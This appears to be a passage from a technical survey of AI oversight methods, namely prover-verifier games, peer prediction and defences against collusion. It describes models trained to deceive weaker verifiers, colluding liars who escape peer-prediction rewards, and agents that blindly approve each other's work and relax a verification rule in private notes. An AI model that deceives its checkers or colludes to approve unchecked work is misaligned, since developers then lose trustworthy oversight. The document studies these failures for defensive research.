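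Anil and colleagues also showed why the training needs a prover that misleads. If the prover always argues for the truth, training doesn't reward the verifier for checking anything. When they froze a verifier trained this way and trained the prover to fool it, the verifier accepted every false claim, whereas a verifier trained in the adversarial game rejected them all.

### Two roles and alternating rounds

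Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to maths word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover has to find the answer as well as justify it. One model plays two provers under different prompts. Both should convince the verifier, the *helpful prover* with correct solutions and the *sneaky prover* with wrong ones. An answer key determines which solutions are correct.

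Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It trains on a mixture of solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning in both roles, against the frozen verifier and on a separate set of problems.

Both models return to their original weights before the next round. Only the collection of solutions carries over, so the verifier keeps training on old tricks as well as new ones.

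Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the solutions written to the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

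The last line puts persuasion ahead of correctness. A helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution that scores below average, but only 0.2 for a wrong one that scores 0.2 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking the maths. With the rule above, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

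### One trick, before and after

OpenAI's summary of the project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes this problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. If Aliya is 3, how old is the father? The correct solution is 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45. An early sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but then writes 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplies correctly but uses 5 in place of Aliya's age, so it gets 3 × 5 = 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father.

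The scores below are invented, and the average score is 0 throughout. The verifier's loss is $-\ln\sigma(V_{\text{correct}}-V_{\text{wrong}})$, which shrinks as the correct solution's score rises relative to the wrong solution's.

| Stage | Score of correct solution | Score of wrong solution | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sneaky prover finds "5 × 9 = 36" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
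| The verifier has trained on such errors | 1.2 | −1.3 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.08 |
| The sneaky prover switches to "3 × 5 = 15" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

The verifier never trains on the prover's problems, so it can't memorise that 36 is wrong. It has to learn something more general, such as checking the multiplication. The sneaky prover then loses a point for the old trick and has to find a subtler one.

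### What the maths experiment found

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and from 100,000 synthetic additions. Current systems are far more capable than these models and can handle much harder problems.

To measure the verifier's robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to fool it, using three different rewards. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for the full 8,000 training steps of the tests. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust,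 possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size can easily predict its mistakes.

The researchers then collected almost 16,000 judgements of solutions from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution. Training for correctness alone had made the solutions long and eventually unintelligible, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is the most encouraging result, because the training used no human judgements.

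People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, which suggests that tricks that work on a small model also work on people. But this result comes from a flawed pilot with ten people who saw the early rounds first, over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. The same pilot included a game with no roles, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. That game made the verifier somewhat more robust, but human accuracy didn't clearly improve.

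The helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a prover trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. Part of the loss may come from using one model as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, while the sneaky prover was learning to give wrong answers.

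More capable models don't automatically write reasoning that weaker models can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening parts of correct reasoning by 12 open models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120B, came 11th in how much its reasoning helped. But across all 12, accuracy and helpfulness had only a weak negative correlation (−0.39). High accuracy doesn't rule out checkable reasoning, since Kimi-K2-Thinking came third in accuracy and first in helpfulness.

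### Letting the verifier ask questions

In these games, the verifier reads one message and decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that Anil and colleagues' guarantee holds only under their restrictions on the players' strategies. In theory, a verifier that can ask follow-up questions can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, as a debate judge can under optimal play.

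Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. They trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The versions with follow-up questions gained the most, improving accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. But some of that gain reflects a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs. Its accuracy rose a great deal once the researchers corrected for this in training.

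They also warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could be used against people. Critics in debate training learned to bluff as a side effect, whereas here the designers reward deception on purpose. Developers can withhold the sneaky prompt after training, but in Kirchner and colleagues' set-up the helpful prover uses the same weights that were trained to deceive.

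### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its work into a checkable solution. Kim and Lee built this as a *decoupled* prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution in one of two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator is given the answer key and has to argue for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell correct answers from wrong ones, as before.

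The sneaky translator earns the verifier's score if its answer is wrong and the score is above average, and −2 otherwise. The faithful translator's reward also depends on whether the solver was right. In this table, scores are relative to the average of the translations of the same solution, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1:

| Faithful translation | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
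|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, scores 1 above average | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps the answer, scores below average | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

Kim and Lee used the 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 new grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3% accuracy.

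The comparison exaggerates the advantage of a separate translator. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without working on the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator can also easily keep the solver's final answer, because its prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it.

Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. They observe that the solutions became shorter and more structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives 42 and 126, then the answer, 168. The sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful translation is shorter than it was before training, but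 it leaves out the addition, which is the one step a reader would need to tell the two apart.

### When the solver is wrong

A faithful translation keeps the original's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In theory this does no harm, because at the equilibrium that Kim and Lee analyse, the verifier rejects every wrong answer. The user is then warned, though still without the right answer.

The protection depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer after translation, which Kim and Lee don't report. Suppose the solver is right on 57 of 100 problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct translations. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 86% of accepted answers are right. If clearer writing makes it accept half of the wrong ones, that falls to about 70%, even though the translator's accuracy is the same.

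The reward may train the translator to make wrong answers more convincing. When the solver is wrong, an above-average score counts against the translator, which is meant to discourage convincing translations. But Kim and Lee compare four translations at a time, so none can score more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A translation that hides the error well enough to score above average therefore loses at most about 1.7 points, while one that makes the error obvious and scores below average loses 2. As a result, training favours translations of a wrong solution that are slightly more convincing than average. Giving the translator its highest reward for a wrong solution when the verifier's score is lowest would fix this, and so would letting it flag the error.

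### Checkable but not necessarily honest

Both versions of the game need an answer key, because the verifier learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and the provers' rewards depend on those labels. Prover-estimator debate, in contrast, uses human verdicts only on small subclaims. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be checkable on labelled problems will stay checkable on unlabelled ones, but they trained on one dataset and didn't test this.

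The verifier's robustness also isn't guaranteed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) derives a limit on how often a false claim gets through, whatever the prover does, but the limit depends on checks with a known chance of catching an error. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random exposes the problem at least 2% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a trained verifier, because a new prover might find a trick that none of the test attacks found.

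Even a perfect check would cover only the written solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that an explanation can be verifiable without describing how the model reached its answer. A translator makes this separation explicit because it writes the explanation after another model has solved the problem.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tested whether reasoning that others can follow is also more candid. They cut off a model's reasoning partway, had three other models continue it, and rewarded the first model when the others reached its answer. They then measured how often the model acknowledged that a user's hint had changed its answer. For Qwen3-14B, the rate rose by about 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 3. Adding separate training on the correct answers more than restored the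 lost accuracy and kept most of the increase in acknowledgements. The model still failed to mention the hint in 20–41% of cases, depending on the test. Hase and Potts got much larger improvements by rewarding a model for revealing what had influenced it.

The game doesn't teach calibrated confidence either. Suppose Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover is only 10% sure of an answer. If it writes a solution that scores 1 point above average, its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. If it admits its doubt and this brings the score below average, its reward is −1. The prover therefore does better by making a convincing case for an answer it considers probably wrong.

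## Scoring answers by how well they predict other models' answers

Peer prediction rewards a model for giving an answer that helps predict what other models answered to the same question. It doesn't need an answer key, as prover-verifier games do, or a judge that can tell good arguments from bad ones, as debate does. The idea is that models that know something about the truth give related answers, so each of their answers is evidence about the others, while an invented answer doesn't help predict what other models said.

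The method comes from economics. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that it makes honesty an equilibrium even when nobody ever learns the truth. This requires participants to start with the same beliefs and to have private information that is related to what the others know. But honesty is one of many equilibria, and babbling (giving uninformative answers) can score at least as well.

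### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned the method into a reward for language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer a question separately. In each round of scoring, one participant is the *source*, whose answer earns the reward, and another is the *target*, whose answer a third model tries to predict. The model that makes the prediction is the *expert*, although it can be much weaker than the participants. The source earns

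$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t),$$

where $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ is the target's answer, and $P$ is the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer with or without having seen the source's. The participants take turns as source and target, while the experts are separate models. A participant's final score combines its rewards as a source across all targets and experts.

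The prompt used to get these probabilities describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions without seeing each other's work. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. A program measures the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, then repeats this with Alice's answers left out. The answers are typically full solutions of 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

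### Why two liars can escape

Suppose two models each lean towards yes or no with equal chance, and their private opinions agree 80% of the time. Without the source's answer, the expert gives a 50% chance to each answer from the target. After seeing the source's answer, it gives an 80% chance that the target said the same. The source therefore earns $\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.47$ when the answers match and $\ln(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$ when they don't. (These units are called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one.) If both models are honest, the average is

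$$0.8\times 0.47 - 0.2\times 0.92 \approx 0.19.$$

If the source reports the opposite of its opinion while the target stays honest, their answers match only 20% of the time, and the source averages −0.64. If both models flip every answer, the answers match 80% of the time again. The table adds the case in which both models say yes to everything:

| Strategy | Answers match | Source's average reward |
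|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 0.19 |
| Source lies alone | 20% | −0.64 |
| Both lie | 80% | 0.19 |
| Both always say yes, and the expert expects honesty | 100% | 0.47 |
| Both always say yes, and the expert knows it | 100% | 0 |

The reward penalizes a lone liar, but two liars earn the same as two honest models because their answers are just as closely related. The last two rows show that if the expert doesn't adapt and keeps treating each yes as an honest opinion, two models that always say yes earn more than twice as much as honest ones.

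### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are distributed, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. In equilibrium, a source's average reward equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing an answer can't add information, so lying earns at most as much reward as telling the truth. Flipping every answer removes no information, so the two liars in the example earn the same reward as two honest models.

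The proof doesn't rule out the reward of 0.47, because it applies to equilibria, where the expert also responds to what the participants are doing. In the theory, the expert gets its own reward for accurate probabilities, but in the experiments it stays fixed. It still has some chance to notice a pattern, such as constant agreement, from the three earlier questions in its prompt.

Models trained on different data won't share the same beliefs, so a second theorem allows these to vary. It assumes that the participants' and experts' beliefs are independent draws from one population and differ only by a limited amount. If the pool is large enough, then with probability $1-\delta$ no member can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by being the only one to lie. With $n$ participants, $m$ experts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible answers, a sufficient size is

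$$m,n \ge \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and $L_0$ limits how far the beliefs differ. With $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, four possible answers, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. A smaller pool may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

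In both theorems, honesty means reporting one's own answer, so neither guarantees that the answer is true. In theory, the reward also favours accurate expressions of doubt, since "probably yes" and "certainly yes" give the expert different information about the target. Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether training on this reward improves calibration.

### Undoing a habit of lying

To test peer prediction as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B to lie by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this without any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on subjects ranging from maths to law. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth the size of each copy. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question formed a training pair, and the researchers trained the lying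 model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO.

This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Choosing the pairs by a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, a model about 50 times as large as the expert.

The result shows that a very weak model can help remove a habit of lying. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't learned to lie, so the result doesn't establish that peer prediction makes ordinary models more truthful. Three of the four participants were honest, so a reward for agreeing with the majority might have worked too. DPO used a fixed set of answers, so the model never had the repeated attempts at earning reward that led to judge hacking in the debate experiments. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that the method is robust to optimisation.

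*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to train three models together. The models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, answer a maths problem one after another, and the last answer serves as the reference. The method scores each earlier response by how much it raises the probability of that reference, using the same difference of logarithms. Training without labels raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three maths datasets. However, each model trains on its own response, and the method gives the most weight to responses that predict the reference worst. Because the score sets these weights and isn't used as a reward, it is hard to credit the gains to rewarding predictive answers.

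### A weak expert can beat a strong one

Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to detect deception without any training. They prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers. The scores separated the two groups better as the participants became larger relative to the expert. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. The pattern also held for participants from different model families, and for the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues produced with RLHF.

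To explain this, Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror, the source to an informant and the target to a defendant. A juror who can't work out what happened relies more on the informant than one who can, so honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony.

Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. When the researchers compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they found these correlations:

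| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The juror comparison doesn't explain this, though it does explain why a strong expert's scores might be uninformative. Peer prediction did best with the 0.5-billion-parameter expert, where it performed about as well as the 3-billion-parameter judge. Only the 7-billion-parameter judge did clearly better. Peer prediction also takes more compute, at 20 to 80 GPU hours for the full set of 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

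All these correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. Averaging by subject gives a correlation of 0.50 between peer-prediction scores and accuracy, but the correlation varies widely between subjects. It is 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for biology, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Mistakes that many models share could also produce a negative correlation, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

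### When liars are no longer a minority

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four in which one, two or three participants were told to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest participants outscored a single liar, but the liars scored higher when there were two or three of them.

The ranking was more reliable with a weaker expert, SmolLM-360M. Honesty still scored higher when two of the four participants were lying, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant that switched from honesty to lying while the others kept their answers lowered its own score on average. So the reward could still favour honesty for each participant when a dishonest majority made the ranking unreliable.

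None of these participants had coordinated their lies or learned from the reward, so the tests show how a dishonest majority affects the scores, but not whether training would lead models to collude. Qiu and colleagues propose making the group larger and more varied to prevent collusion, but in slides for a talk on the paper they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

### Paying judges for informative verdicts

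In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward models for judging answers instead of giving them. One model answers a batch of questions, and three models of about 7 billion parameters each judge whether each answer is right. The rewards depend on how the verdicts of each pair of judges are related.

For each pair of judges, a program splits the batch in half and makes a two-by-two table of verdicts for each half. Let $a$ be the number of answers that both judges accept, $d$ the number that both reject, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers for the two kinds of disagreement. The *determinant* of the table is $ad-bc$. A judge's score is the product of the two determinants, summed over its peers.

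Suppose there are eight questions, and an honest judge accepts two answers and rejects two in each half. This is what a second judge earns from being paired with it:

| Second judge's verdicts | Determinant in each half | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the honest judge's | 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite every time | 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 | (−4) × (−4) = 16 |

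A judge that accepts everything gets no reward, even if every other judge does the same. This closes the loophole that a fixed expert leaves open in Qiu and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a judge's expected reward, but reversing every verdict ties with it, even when only one judge does so. They keep the judges close to their original behaviour, which makes a switch to reversed verdicts less likely.

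Over ten rounds, an algorithm adjusts the probabilities that the judges assign to their verdicts, without updating any weights. The majority vote becomes the result. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the vote was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 78.0%. The best judge alone scored 82.9% there, so pooling the judges added only about four points. On the very difficult GPQA questions, the vote was right 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

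Chen and colleagues didn't use the payments as a training reward, so their experiment doesn't show whether they would make a good one. Their proof also assumes that the judges' opinions are independent once the truth is known, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. But judges can make the same mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the generator wrongly claimed that a mouse running from a coyote is a learned behaviour. All three judges accepted the answer before the game, and two still accepted it afterwards.

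### When most peers believe the same false thing

Qiu and colleagues' slides include a question from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam. If a circle with a radius of 1 rolls around a circle with a radius of 3, how many times does it rotate before it returns to its starting point? The correct answer is 4 rather than the obvious 3, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn, and even the person who set the question got it wrong.

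Suppose the expert gives a 60% chance that a participant will answer 3 and a 40% chance that it will answer 4. Seeing a source answer 3 raises the first figure to 80%, and seeing it answer 4 lowers it to 30%. If nine out of ten peers answer 3, the source's average rewards are

$$\text{for 3: } 0.9\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.19,$$

$$\text{for 4: } 0.9\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}\approx -0.57.$$

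Training on these rewards would teach a model that knows the correct answer to give the wrong one. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern averages over the whole distribution of answers that everyone expects. A model that recognises a trick question has extra information, because it can tell that its peers will probably get the question wrong, and it can get a higher reward by giving the same wrong answer.

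Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can, in principle, help the expert predict less-informed peers. For example, a solution that explains why 3 is so tempting might lead the expert to predict that answer. But they concede in their slides that a participant has no incentive to report a piece of information if it knows that no other participant has it.

The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a related method, deals with this by also asking each respondent to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents answer 4 and expect 20% of the group to agree with them, while the other 70% answer 3 and expect only 5% to answer 4. The method combines these predictions with a geometric mean, giving about 7.6% for 4. Because 30% actually answered 4, that answer scores $\ln(0.30/0.076)\approx 1.4$, while 3 scores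 about −0.25. A smaller term for the accuracy of the predictions also favours those who answered 4. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses the same kind of information to work out which answer is right, even when the majority is wrong.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train models to resist pressure from users. For each true-or-false question, a 3-billion-parameter model read a user's opinion and then wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. The rewards came entirely from comparing these responses. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

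That is a good result for a method without labels, but it was strongest for this one model. Of four other models, one improved clearly under one of two prompts and the rest changed little. Training used about 80 times as much computation as two methods that used labels and did similarly well. The reason for the improvement is also uncertain, because rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, even though that reward doesn't depend on the model's own answer.

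The Bayesian Truth Serum helps only if some respondents have the right answer. Here, all 64 come from the same model. If they all give the same false answer and confidently predict that the others will too, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. Their reward, like Qiu and colleagues', also can't distinguish a group that tells the truth from one that reverses every answer.

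Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55–59% of the questions in three medical tests, and 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models at 25 times the cost of a single answer didn't consistently improve accuracy on any kind of question they tested.

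Choosing models from different companies may not provide the variety that peer prediction needs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among models that judge which responses are better. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one, and more accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. Developers therefore need to measure how often their chosen models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Letting the models talk first doesn't replace this check, since *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that discussion led some groups of small models to agree confidently on false claims.

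Evidence from outside the group is more promising. *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asked the question again. The majority abandoned 14–27% of the wrong answers and only 3–6% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested.

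## Keeping agents from approving each other's work unchecked

Collusion rewards all the players but defeats the purpose of the game. In peer prediction, for example, two models can collude by both reversing every answer. Games in which agents check each other's work are especially vulnerable to collusion, because both agents can gain by approving each other's work without good reason.

### Collusion needs no agreement

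When a critic fools a judge, the solver loses reward and so has a reason to expose the trick, but when players collude, they all gain and none has a reason to report it. Their collusion harms someone outside the game, such as a developer who takes an approval to mean that another agent checked the work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many promising safety methods, including debate, rely on AI systems not cooperating with each other.

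A definition of collusion based only on outcomes for the players and their victims suits training games well, because two policies can drift into rewarded behaviour, such as approving everything, without communicating about it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists three common elements of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) require only the last, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it or intend it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) adopts a version of their definition that depends only on outcomes.

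Agents may also coordinate through unmonitored channels. *Colosseum* (2026) found that a private channel can increase collusion even between otherwise benign agents.

### A rule that the agents can't satisfy

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game in which collusion develops gradually. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both use tools to do their own tasks, such as looking for a bug in code. They then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's answer.

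An agent may accept its peer's work only after receiving the complete log of the peer's tool calls. But each message can hold only 200 characters, and a log usually has between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so the agent must reject the work to follow the rule.

At the end of the episode, both agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict, whichever of them gave it. They learn whether their verdicts were right, write a private note about why they earned the points they did, and carry the history into the next episode. An agent that followed the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong, because its peer's work was correct.

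An episode is collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of games had at least one collusive episode. Stronger models weren't safer. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but colluded in 82% of episodes, compared with 14% for Gemma 4 31B.

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced the change through the agents' private notes. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting when they wrote such a note accepted in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. These figures alone don't prove that the notes cause the change, because an agent that is about to start accepting may write differently.

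### Why accepting blindly pays

Suppose a peer's work is correct with probability $p$. An agent without the log earns an average of $10p$ points per verdict if it accepts and $10(1-p)$ if it rejects, so accepting scores higher whenever $p$ is above one half. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule by rejecting earned 1.3.

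Each agent gains by accepting its partner's work regardless of what the partner does, so the pair can end up approving all of each other's work without coordinating. Blind acceptance is also a reasonable guess about a particular piece of work, since only 13% of the work is wrong, but an agent that accepts everything can't help anyone find that 13%.

The obvious fix is to penalise the acceptance of wrong work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Blind acceptance still pays more if

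$$p-(1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p)-p,$$

which simplifies to

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.87$, the penalty has to exceed about 11. At 0.95 it has to exceed 36, and at 0.99, 196. The required penalty grows without bound as the agents improve, so a penalty that works today may fail after the next round of training. Luo and colleagues point out that if a developer set an enormous penalty from the start, a few rare mistakes would dominate the training signal.

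### A habit that outlasts its reward

Changing the payoffs may also come too late. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a shorter version of the game with three models and saved 15 histories per model in which a pair had already colluded twice. Each pair then continued from the same point under different conditions. The table shows how often they colluded in the next four or five episodes:

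| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice announces that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded, so rewards started the collusion and memory sustained it. Only nine of the 45 pairs had begun with an explicit agreement.

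In theory, the 10-point penalty is large enough. An acceptance without the log now loses $10(1-p)$ points on average, while a rejection gains the same amount. But the agents had only four episodes to notice this, and most didn't unless a message explained the penalty. Training would give a policy many more chances, so this result applies to agents that learn from their memory, not to what a penalty could achieve in training.

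Cahyono also lifted the message limit and planted faulty work. The agents immediately began using the complete logs, and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Accepting a summary had been a fairly reasonable response to a rule they couldn't follow, and they stopped once they could follow it. These pairs were the ones that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to collude might give up the habit more easily.

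### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, trains agents to resist this pressure. The agents still see the same points and feedback, but the training updates use a different reward:

| What the reviewer has | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log, and the work is correct | 1 | −1 |
| The complete log, and the work is wrong | −1 | 1 |
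| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting beats accepting for every value of $p$, so no penalty needs tuning. An agent that obtains the log and judges the work correctly earns 1, which is more than it would earn by rejecting everything. Training therefore includes games in which the agents can send their logs.

A ten-episode game involves hundreds of model calls, only 20 of which are verdicts. PROVE rewards each call for the outcome it controls:

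- A verdict earns its own reward from the table.
- A message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, because it affects what each of them can check.
- A private note earns the reward for the agent's next verdict.
- A call made while solving a task earns 1 if the agent's own answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

The program compares each call with the same call in three other attempts at the same tasks. Suppose one attempt contains a single blind acceptance, in episode 5, while the other three each contain two, in episodes 3 and 4. The first attempt has the best total, so training on totals would reinforce everything in it, including the blind acceptance. Comparing episode 5 separately shows that the other attempts did better by rejecting, so training discourages the acceptance.

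Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65 of the 100 test episodes to one. Agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training, a difference well within the noise. The reward for solving tasks seems to matter. After four updates, a version trained without it had a task success rate of 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method, and colluded more.

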